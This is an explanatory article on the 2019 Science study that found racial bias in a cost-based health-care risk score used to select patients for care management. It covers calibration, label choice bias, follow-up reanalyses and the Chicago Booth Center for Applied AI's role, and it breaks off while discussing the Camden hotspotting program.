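# The Chicago Booth Center for Applied AI and the Study of Racial Bias in a Health-Care Risk Score

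## The risk score, the care programs it feeds and the people who studied it

A health-care risk score is a number that ranks patients by a predicted quantity, often the cost of their care in the coming year. Hospitals and insurers in the United States use these scores to choose patients for care management programs, which give extra help to a limited number of people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, commercial tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published a study of one of the most widely used tools, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, in the journal *Science*. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the score predicted cost rather than illness. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the study's four authors, was the first faculty director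 of the Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The Center later drew on the study for a guide to auditing other algorithms.

### What a care management program offers

These programs are for patients who have several long-term illnesses, take many drugs, see several doctors and are often in the hospital. Each patient is assigned someone to keep track of their care. Kodner (2015), in *Managing high-risk patients*, describes a well-documented program that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston started in 2006 for costly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. A nurse case manager in the primary care practice assessed each patient's needs and drew up a care plan with the doctor. The nurse also explained treatments, reminded patients of appointments, arranged transport, and got an email and a page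 whenever a patient came to the emergency department. A pharmacist reviewed the drugs of patients who took many, and a small team handled psychiatric and substance abuse problems.

This kind of help takes a lot of staff time. The program at Massachusetts General had twelve nurses, each looking after about 180 to 220 patients, so it had room for about 2,400 people. The practices involved had 15,230 Medicare patients, and the hospital used past costs, a government risk score and some eligibility rules to select 2,619 of them, or about one in six. These patients were very sick, and on average they had been in the hospital 3.4 times in a year and had cost Medicare $22,500 each. An independent evaluator compared them with similar patients of doctors at other Boston-area medical centers and found fewer admissions, fewer emergency visits and lower spending, though Kodner also reports no effect on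 readmissions.

A place in a care program is worth having, but most patients will not get one. Places were even scarcer at the hospital in the 2019 study, where enrolled patients made up 1.3 percent of the sample.

Hospitals have a financial reason to run these programs because of how insurers pay them. Under traditional fee-for-service, the insurer pays for each visit and procedure, so a hospital loses income when it keeps a patient well enough to stay at home. A risk-based contract passes some of the financial risk to the hospital, which gains if its patients' care costs less than expected and can lose if it costs more. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that the researchers wrote, in materials for the study, that hospitals had adopted tools like this one to manage such contracts. Every patient in the study was covered by one.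 A hospital paid this way wants to know which patients are about to become expensive, not only which are about to become ill, and this partly explains why the programs came to rely on a cost prediction.

### From benefit to need, and from need to cost

Suppose a hospital has 100 places and 10,000 patients. Ideally it would give the places to the people who would gain the most from them. For any one patient *i*, the gain is the difference between two outcomes:

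benefit of *i* = (health of *i* with the program) − (health of *i* without it)

Nobody observes both terms for the same person in the same year, so estimating the difference is a problem of causal inference. The problem is hard because it requires a separate estimate for each patient, not just an average over the whole program.

Health systems get around this difficulty by assuming that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most, as Obermeyer and colleagues state openly. If benefit always rises with need, ranking patients by need also ranks them by benefit, so the hospital can fill its places from the top of the list without estimating anyone's benefit. It only has to predict next year's need from last year's records, which is an ordinary prediction problem of the kind that machine learning handles well. The study accepts this assumption as a premise. Not every program relies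 on it. In *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022) developed a score of expected benefit from the records of an earlier case management program and used it to choose patients for a new one.

Databases do not record health need directly, however, so a developer has to choose a recorded variable to use instead. The label is the variable that an algorithm is trained to predict. A proxy is a measurable variable that stands in for something that cannot be measured directly. In the score under study, the label was total medical cost, which served as a proxy for health need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, and insurers already have the cost data.

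Other programs choose patients differently. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* describes how one program for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes, changed its method. In 2009 the program relied mostly on referrals from doctors and hospitals, along with a points system that counted factors such as high past costs, diabetes, asthma, and eight or more medications. In 2011 it added a measure of unexpectedly high costs from hospital visits that better care might have prevented, and in 2013 it added the predicted risk of a hospital stay within twelve months. These methods are all meant to find patients whom extra care would help, but they would not select the same patients.

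### How the score works

The algorithm calculates the risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer. It uses the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It does not use race, so patients with identical claims get identical scores whatever their race.

The developer builds the score from the records of past patients with two consecutive years on file. The algorithm learns which patterns in the first year's claims are associated with high total spending in the second. The developer can then apply it to patients whose second year is still to come. Obermeyer and colleagues write *X* for the claims of patient *i* in year *t* − 1, *R* for the resulting risk score for year *t*, and *C* for the label, which is the patient's total cost in year *t*.

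At the hospital they studied, the score came into play once a year, during the enrollment period for the care management program. The hospital ranked its patients by score and drew two lines:

| Position in the ranking | What happened |
|---|---|
| Above the 97th percentile | The system identified the patient for enrollment automatically |
| From the 55th to the 97th percentile | The patient's primary care doctor received background information from medical records and claims, and a prompt to consider enrollment |
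| Below the 55th percentile | No referral from the score |

A very high score did not guarantee a place in the program. About 3 in 100 patients scored above the upper threshold, more than twice the share who enrolled. Enrollment also depended on the doctor's judgment, and patients had to belong to an eligible practice, live outside a nursing home and keep continuous insurance. For patients below the 55th percentile, nothing prompted the doctor to consider the program.

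How would anyone tell whether such a score treats two groups alike? The study's main test is calibration across groups, the property that patients with the same score have, on average, the same outcome whatever their group. With *Y* for the outcome and E for an average, the condition is

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

or in words: take all the patients with a given score, split them by race, and the two averages of *Y* should match. There are other definitions of fairness. One asks that the algorithm's decisions select equal shares of each group, another that people who turn out alike should have had the same average score beforehand. These conditions cannot in general all hold together, and Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration as the closest to the way hospitals use the score.

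The formula leaves *Y* open, and the choice of *Y* determines what it tests. Using next year's cost tests whether the score does what its developer built it to do, while using next year's health tests whether it does what the hospital wants from it. The researchers ran both tests, measuring health mainly by active chronic conditions, the number of long-term illnesses for which a patient had care in a given year. The score came close to passing the first test and failed the second.

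### Access, independence and money

Few outsiders could have run that second test, because companies that sell risk scores generally don't disclose how they work. Outside researchers can document a disparity by comparing an algorithm's outputs for different groups, but to find the cause they need the input data, the scores and the objective, meaning the quantity the algorithm was trained to predict. Even researchers who work with an insurer's own data may lack this information. *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid* analyzed people whom UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer, had found eligible for a case management program, partly based on its own risk score. The University of California, Los Angeles researchers on that study did not know any of the score's components or how the insurer had derived it.

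Obermeyer and colleagues got their data through a large academic hospital that used the product. They had the claims, the scores and the label for nearly 50,000 Black and White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They could also link each score to the diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the patient's medical records, and so see how sick people with a given score were. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), they were studying the effects of care management programs when they came upon the disparity during routine statistical checks.

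The manufacturer played no part in the analysis, and Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the company until their work was complete. They took no money from it, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. They began an unpaid collaboration with the company only afterward. A grant from the National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation funded the study. This independence removes one common reason to doubt the result, though it does not make the result right. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from releasing the patient records, so they published their code with a synthetic dataset of artificial records that imitate the real ones. Other researchers can use these to check the method, but they cannot check the original records.

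### The product behind the paper

The published paper does not name the algorithm or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* pointed out. Within a day, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* had both identified the seller as Optum, the health-services arm of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns UnitedHealthcare. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) collects this coverage from October 24. On October 25, New York's financial services superintendent and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and named the product, Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it.

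UnitedHealth did not dispute the identification. In a reply quoted by Government Technology, it said the researchers themselves had confirmed how well the product's model forecast cost, "which is what it was designed to do."

Optum has given answers that are hard to reconcile about whether the hospital was using the product as intended. In the statement that Nature printed, the company called the researchers' conclusion misleading, but described the cost model as one of many elements "intended to be used to select patients for clinical engagement programs," the most important being the doctor's expertise. A spokesperson later told the magazine Undark, in a report carried by Massive Science, that the study rested on "one health system's incorrect use" of a tool for forecasting costs, which was not meant to help doctors make care decisions. The earlier statement is much closer to what the hospital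 did, which was to use the score to pick out candidates and, for most of them, leave the next step to a doctor.

### The Center for Applied AI

On the published record, the Center's only connection to the 2019 paper is Mullainathan, though some of the assistants thanked in the paper may also have had ties to it. Mullainathan came to Booth from Harvard in 2018, and the school launched the Center in 2019 with him at its head. *Science* had received the paper by March of that year. The paper gives his affiliation as the Booth School, lists the other three authors under the University of California, Berkeley, and two Boston hospitals, and does not mention the Center. Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, the lead author, designed the study, raised the money and carried out the analysis.

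The Center's institutional connection to the study came after publication. UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* reports that the Center set up an Algorithmic Bias Initiative in November 2019 to help health-care organizations apply the findings. The initiative led to the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* of 2021. In *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, the study's funder, NIHCM, relayed the researchers' offer of free help with other algorithms and gave the Center's email address as the contact.

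An anonymous donor gave the Center $21 million in 2022, part of it as an endowment. Mullainathan was still in charge when Chicago Booth announced the gift. He moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 2024 and holds a post there in both computer science and economics, according to the MIT School of Engineering's page *Sendhil Mullainathan*. The Center's faculty director is now Sanjog Misra, a professor of marketing and applied AI who studies pricing, targeting and consumer choice.

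In 2026 the Center supports AI research by Booth faculty. Chicago Booth's *New Funded Research at CAAI* lists subjects ranging from surgery and lending to climate policy and the wording of headlines. The Center also holds workshops and trains MBA students. According to Chicago Booth's *Meet Our Team*, it works with health providers on the Nightingale Project, which builds anonymized collections of medical images and other diagnostic data for researchers.

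## Accurate for cost, inaccurate for illness: what the study found

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients who received primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured, about 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the results. Each patient had one record per year, for a total of about 100,000. Patients had reported their own race to the hospital. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, and kept people who reported another race or ethnicity out of the White group.

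On average, the Black patients were almost three years younger than the White patients but had 58 percent more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Their care cost only 12 percent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540), and their average score was only two percentile points higher.

### One score, two outcomes

The researchers ran the calibration test on the score *R* twice, once with *H*, the patient's health in the year the score covers, and once with *C*, the patient's cost in that year:

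illness: E[*H* | *R*, White] = E[*H* | *R*, Black]

cost: E[*C* | *R*, White] = E[*C* | *R*, Black]

Both equations can hold if equally sick patients cost the same on average, regardless of race. If one group costs less at every level of illness, a score that satisfies the cost equation will generally not satisfy the illness equation.

Calibration conflicts with other measures of fairness, such as equalized odds, which compares how an algorithm classified people from different groups who had the same outcome. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with the same underlying rates. Suppose a score is calibrated for illness but imperfect, so that some high scorers turn out healthy. The sicker group has more high scorers and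 therefore more of these false alarms, and its healthy members will usually have had higher scores than the other group's healthy members. If a developer lowered the sicker group's scores to remove this difference, the scores would no longer be calibrated.

The Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, so the researchers had to choose between measures of fairness. They used calibration because a hospital that selects patients by score needs a given score to represent the same level of need in every patient.

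### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 26 percent more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8).

A count like this gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. To check severity, the researchers used measurements from the medical records: blood pressure, cholesterol, blood tests for kidney function and anemia, and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. At equal scores, Black patients had worse results on all five. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies of other populations, the researchers calculated that differences of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 percent, respectively. These percentages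 are not based on deaths among the hospital's patients.

The care management program could have distorted the comparison by making the high scorers who enrolled healthier by the end of the year than they would otherwise have been. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), an outside re-analysis of the synthetic data the researchers released, reports that they also found no difference by race in the program's effects.

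### Nearly the same cost

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar health-care costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the year the score covered and White patients cost $4,995, a gap of about 3 percent. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a gap of about 4 percent. The score was therefore slightly too low for Black patients on cost as well as on illness, but the cost gaps were much smaller than the 26 percent difference in chronic conditions.

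The two results fit together because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 when the specific illnesses were held constant, so differences in which illnesses people had accounted for a little over a third of the larger figure. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. That pattern would fit patients getting care late, after a chronic illness has got out of control.

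To see how this affects selection, suppose, using invented numbers, that care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition in group A and $1,600 in group B, and that a program admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A patient in group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient in group B needs five. The predicted costs in this example are exactly right, so a more accurate cost model would not help. Hiding group membership from the algorithm would not help either, because group B's lower costs are already in the records.

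### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Obermeyer and colleagues consider two broad explanations and rely on other research for both. One is poverty. Insured patients can still live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave a job or a child, or not know when to see a doctor. Because race and income are correlated in the United States, these obstacles would affect Black patients more often.

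The other explanation is that race affects care directly, through discrimination or through the relationship between doctor and patient. The strongest evidence the researchers cite is a trial in Oakland, California, in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less. Some trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also documented that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance when judging their pain tolerance.

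The hospital's data cannot separate these explanations. Lower spending on equally ill Black patients could also mean that White patients received care they did not need. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Black patients' blood pressure was less well controlled at the same score. The cause doesn't affect the calibration result, since any lasting gap in spending between equally ill Black and White patients would produce it.

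### What the figure of 46.5 percent measures

Black patients made up 17.7 percent of the patients whom the hospital identified automatically, which is the best-known number from the study. This was higher than their share of the sample, about 12 percent, but they were still underrepresented given how sick they were.

To measure the shortfall, the researchers simulated a selection with no illness gap at the cutoff. They took a White patient above the cutoff and a Black patient below it, and compared how many active chronic conditions each had. If the Black patient was sicker, they swapped the two. They repeated this until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The selected group was then 46.5 percent Black.

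The paper's abstract describes this as the share of Black patients "receiving additional help" once the disparity is remedied. Chicago Booth's summary similarly reports that 46.5 percent would have been Black without the bias. Both wordings wrongly suggest that the number is a forecast of what a fair score would do.

No score could make these swaps, because they depend on how many conditions each patient had in the year after the scoring, which a hospital doesn't know when it chooses patients. The swaps also depend on race, which the algorithm does not use, and they go in only one direction, so a very sick White patient with a low score never gets a place. A ranking of everyone by actual illness would include such patients, so it would probably produce a Black share lower than 46.5 percent. When the researchers trained a new score to predict chronic conditions, its highest-risk group was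 26.7 percent Black.

Patients who were automatically identified did not necessarily get help, because doctors and eligibility rules also affected who enrolled. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black.

In the simulation, about 29 of every 100 places above the cutoff would have to go from White to Black patients before the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the simulated selection would include about 12 percent of Black patients and 2 percent of White patients, compared with about 4 and 3 percent under the actual score.

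### Illness that nobody recorded

The study has health measures only for patients whom someone saw and tested. A person who gets no care for their diabetes isn't recorded as having active diabetes. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors probably missed more of their illnesses. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, a study of Black and White people on Medicaid, treats its spending gaps as a lower bound because Black enrollees use fewer services and so have fewer documented conditions than equally healthy White enrollees. By the same reasoning, the true difference at the 97th percentile would be larger than the 4.8 against 3.8 recorded conditions.

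Some of the error could also make Black patients look sicker than they were. They had more emergency visits and hospital stays, and a hospital stay tends to add several diagnoses to a record at once. Missing diagnoses still seem the more likely problem, because Black patients get less care for the same illness.

Laboratory values are less reliable evidence than blood pressure, which clinics measure at almost every visit. Doctors order an HbA1c test mainly for people who have diabetes or might have it. If Black patients get the test only when their illness is further along, those with a result will be sicker than Black patients as a whole, and comparing them with white patients will exaggerate the gap.

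HbA1c has a further weakness, which is that it runs higher in Black people than in White people with the same blood sugar:

- *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, a review, includes a study of people without diabetes in which the difference was 0.19 percentage points.
- *The Sickle Effect* reports adjusted averages of 6.18 percent for Black people and 5.78 percent for White people, all with mildly impaired blood sugar control, and says that the reason is unknown.
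- *Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes*, a meta-analysis, includes a study in which the difference remained after researchers adjusted for two separate measures of blood glucose.

If differences of this size also apply to the hospital's patients, they would account for between a third and two thirds of the 0.6-point gap, and the 30 percent mortality figure would shrink accordingly. But the main finding is based on the count of conditions, not on HbA1c, and blood pressure is its best supporting evidence.

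### Other data and other scores

Several groups have reanalyzed the synthetic records that the researchers released. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reports that these records are good enough to reproduce the main analyses. It then divides patients into high and low groups at the 55th percentile, once by cost and once by chronic conditions. Of the high-illness patients, 38 percent fell in the low-cost group, so cost is a weaker proxy for illness than their overall correlation might suggest. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of three possible labels using 1,024 records from a health-care claims dataset. These studies check the calculations and extend the methods, but they do not show whether the pattern exists in other hospitals or products.

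*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) used a survey that represents the US population outside institutions. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy trained a model on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015 to predict who would be in the tenth with the highest health-care costs the following year, then applied it to a new group surveyed in 2015 and 2016. Among the people with the highest predicted costs, Black people had an average of 5.18 chronic conditions and White people had 4.89. The model placed 6.8 percent of Black people and 10.7 percent of White people in this top group.

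The gap in conditions is only about 6 percent, far smaller than at the hospital. Black people in the survey reported slightly fewer conditions overall, which may explain part of their lower selection rate. But unlike hospital records, the survey also asked people to rate their own health, which doesn't require a diagnosis. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), Black people in the top group rated their physical health at 3.90 and White people at 3.55. Black people in that group also spent about twice as many nights in the hospital the following year as White people did.

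The actuarial firm Milliman sells rival risk scores that also predict cost, but a test of one of its models found little difference in illness between Black and White patients with the highest scores. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 Black Medicare beneficiaries with an equal number of White beneficiaries of similar ages. In the top 3 percent of scores, Black beneficiaries averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White beneficiaries 21.7. The difference stayed below 5 percent in all 10,000 random resamples, and it reversed when they drew another set of White beneficiaries.

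Rode and Leida work for Milliman, so they were evaluating their own employer's product. They had no laboratory values, left out people with end-stage kidney disease, and acknowledge that undiagnosed illness would not show up. Even so, their result means that a score can predict cost without showing this kind of bias. They attribute this to the design of their models, which don't use past costs, rely little on procedure codes, and factor in whether a diagnosis came from an emergency department or a planned visit.

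Milliman's averages suggest another reason. The Black beneficiaries cost $978 a month and the White beneficiaries $915, with almost the same number of chronic conditions (9.4 and 9.3). Black patients at the hospital in the 2019 study cost less than equally sick White patients, but that apparently wasn't true in Milliman's sample, so a score based on cost would be unlikely to underrate how sick the Black beneficiaries were.

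Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) provide some independent support for the idea that design matters. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, they used the synthetic records to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and one with 128, all about current health. Whatever the size of the program, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients.

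Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding an input can make a prediction worse when the label is a proxy, even though more information usually helps. Suppose that, with the other inputs held fixed, an input tends to rise with the proxy and fall with the true outcome. Under fairly general conditions, leaving it out then improves the prediction of the true outcome. Past spending could have a similar effect. If two patients have the same diagnoses but different past bills, the bills help to predict next year's spending but may reveal little about who is sicker.

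This experiment does not isolate the effect of past costs, because the larger model also used race, which the commercial score excludes. Leaving out past costs does not always remove the gap. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy's survey model also omitted them and still showed a gap, though it used race as well.

Scores that predict something other than cost give mixed results. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested scores that predict readmission, using data from Maryland and Florida. The scores more often wrongly flagged Black patients as high risk and more often missed White patients who did return. If such a score decided who got extra help, these errors would favor Black patients. In *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model*, by contrast, Black men with advanced prostate cancer needed more illness besides the cancer, and higher levels of a blood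 marker for it, to get the same risk score as White men. Those models predicted survival, so Black and White patients with equal scores can differ in how ill they are even when the score does not predict cost.

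## Label choice bias: predicting the wrong quantity

The hospital wanted to find the patients who would be sickest in the coming year, but it used a score that predicted which patients would cost the most. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, the Center for Applied AI's guide, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call the quantity an algorithm should predict its "ideal target" and the variable it does predict its "actual target". Label choice bias results from the two targets differing more for one group than for another.

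The comparison between groups is essential to the definition, because every proxy differs somewhat from the thing it stands in for. Put need and cost on one scale, for instance by pricing every patient's illness at the same standard rates. Write *N* for need, *C* for cost and *M* = *N* − *C* for the amount by which cost understates need. Among patients with the same score *R*, the gap in need between Black and White patients is then the sum of two other gaps:

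E[*N* | *R*, Black] − E[*N* | *R*, White] = (E[*C* | *R*, Black] − E[*C* | *R*, White]) + (E[*M* | *R*, Black] − E[*M* | *R*, White])

The bracket with *C* is the cost gap at equal scores, which was only about 3 to 4 percent at the hospital. The bracket with *M* is the label choice bias. It would be zero if cost understated everyone's need by the same amount, say $1,000, so a crude proxy can still treat two groups alike.

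### The argument, premise by premise

The case against the score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The hospital intends the care management program for the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. The score ranks patients by their predicted cost.
3. Black patients cost less than White patients with the same needs.
4. So if the score predicts cost accurately, Black patients have to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

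Nobody disputes the second premise. The researchers had the label in their data, and UnitedHealth replied that the model was designed to forecast cost. The third premise was true of the patients at this hospital but apparently not of those in Milliman's Medicare sample. The first premise is the most open to challenge, and the trials of care programs discussed below provide evidence about it.

From these premises, Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that predicts cost accurately is "necessarily" biased on health. This bias can arise even when the developer isn't prejudiced and the model is well built. The argument also applies outside medicine. Lenders' algorithms predict outcomes related to income, which reflect disparities in jobs and pay, and policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch.

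### How the idea developed

Two of the researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, had raised the underlying problem two years earlier in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They pointed out that health data are an imperfect measure of both the outcome to be predicted, *y*, and the inputs, *x*. Medical records reflect how patients and doctors behave as well as how ill the patients are. For example, people tend to use more care when insurance pays for it, which economists call moral hazard. An algorithm trained on these records can reproduce and even magnify their errors.

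The 2019 study gave a concrete example of this general worry, with an identified label and a measured gap between two groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then presented the mechanism as a separate kind of algorithmic bias in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). They argued that training on mismeasured proxies can spread racial bias at scale and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds.

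Label choice bias is hard to detect because the usual checks compare predictions with the label, and the cost score would have passed them. The industry's benchmark had the same weakness, since the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues conclude that no automated check can reveal label choice bias, and that a person has to state the ideal target and test the algorithm against it.

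Mullainathan has since applied the idea to cases that don't involve a comparison between groups. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) discusses recommender systems, which predict what people will click on to infer what they prefer. People also click without thinking, so a system can predict clicks very well and still get their preferences wrong.

### Unrepresentative data and the use of race

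Some algorithms predict the right quantity but are less accurate for one group. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to estimate the oxygen level in the blood, which is what a doctor wants to know, but its estimates are less accurate for Black patients. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues think this is probably because the developers relied mainly on data from White patients. More data from Black patients could improve the device, but it would not fix the cost score, because it would only make the estimates of their lower costs more accurate.

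Leaving out race does not solve the problem either, as the commercial score shows. When the label is right, leaving out race can cause bias. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues used national survey data on about 18,000 adults to estimate diabetes risk. A model based on age and body mass index underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for White people. Adding race and ethnicity corrected this.

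These errors would affect who gets screened. Research suggests that screening is generally worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5 percent. For a slim 30-year-old Asian patient, the model without race estimated a risk of 1.15 percent, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that estimate was close to 2 percent. Using the model for everyone would deny screening to nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and would lead to screening for about 9 percent of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of medical algorithms, such as discouraging the belief that race is a biological cause of disease, but they show that doing so can harm patients.

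Adding race to the cost score would have left most of the illness gap in place. Black patients cost about 3 to 4 percent more than White patients with the same score, so adding race would have raised their predicted costs by only about that much. Whether including race helps or hurts depends on the label. In data where a score without race overestimates Black patients' costs, adding race would lower their scores and widen the gap.

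### Three scores from the same records

To see how much the label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new scores in the same way, without using race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted active chronic conditions. They trained the scores on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each score.

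| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. The patients selected with the new label account for about 27 percent less of the hospital's total costs and about 41 percent more of its patients' chronic conditions. The researchers stress that all three scores predict all three outcomes reasonably well. That is fair, but the choice of label would still matter to a hospital trying to find its most expensive patients.

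The loss is smaller when measured in avoidable costs. The total-cost score captures 18.7 percent of them and the chronic-conditions score 18.2 percent, so a hospital trying to prevent emergencies would lose almost nothing by switching from the first to the second. The avoidable-cost score would capture more than either, and it also selects more Black patients than the total-cost score.

These results cannot tell a hospital which label to choose. Each score does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, as one would expect. The researchers' formal test for label choice bias has the same limit. It asks whether two scores, *R* and *R*′, trained on different labels, select equal shares of Black patients above a threshold *t* that marks out groups of similar size:

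p[Black | *R* > *t*] = p[Black | *R*′ > *t*]

If the shares differ, the choice of label affects who gets selected. Calling one label biased also requires arguing that the other is closer to the ideal target.

The right baseline for the 26.7 percent is the 14.1 percent from the new total-cost score. The commercial score's 17.7 percent is less suitable because its developer trained it on national data, while the researchers trained their scores on the hospital's own patients. The 26.7 percent is not comparable with the simulated 46.5 percent, because the simulation used race and later health, which the score that produced the 26.7 percent did not use, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure the bias that remains after the label is changed.

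### Could doctors correct the score?

Optum's main public objection was that doctors' expertise matters more than the cost model. If doctors passed over healthier patients with high scores and enrolled sicker ones, a biased score might do little harm.

The hospital's enrollment records allow a partial test. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3 percent of the sample, with groups of the same size that four simulated rules would have chosen. Two rules kept the actual enrollment rate in each percentile band of the commercial score and changed only which patients were chosen within it. The other two ignored the bands and used the researchers' own scores.

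| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each band | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions within each band | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

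The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the correction. The difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.83), and the Black share of the program is 18.2 percent in the paper's summary of its sample. The patients who enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than patients drawn at random from the same bands would have had.

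The third row of the table partly supports Optum's objection. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band would have brought the Black share to 26.9 percent, close to the 29.2 percent from choosing that way across the whole sample. So information beyond the cost score could have offset much of the score's effect, as Optum assumed, but it didn't do so at this hospital.

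This doesn't prove that the doctors chose badly. They may have considered things that a count of conditions leaves out, such as a patient's living situation or willingness to take part. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrollment, and the simulations could not include most of them. Still, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will make up for a biased score.

### Is need the right target?

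A hospital on a risk-based contract may want its care management program to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this is at least part of the goal, and that patients with high future costs might benefit most. But if the goal is savings, the ideal target is the amount the program would save on each patient, and total cost is a poor proxy for that. Some patients are expensive every year, with or without the program. The researchers cite evidence that care programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

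In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat label choice bias as one of several problems with proxy labels. They point out that joining a treatment program can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. Even a hospital that cares only about money has a reason to change the label from total cost to avoidable cost, which better fits the aim of saving money. In the experiment, the avoidable-cost label selected a group that was 21.0 percent Black, compared with 14.1 percent for total cost.

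A more serious challenge is that the sickest patients may not benefit most. In the MIT lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) identifies the link between need and benefit as the key assumption behind these algorithms. The best-known test of a program for very sick patients took place in Camden, New Jersey, where the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital data to find people who were repeatedly admitted. This approach, called hotspotting, attracted national attention and spread to other cities.

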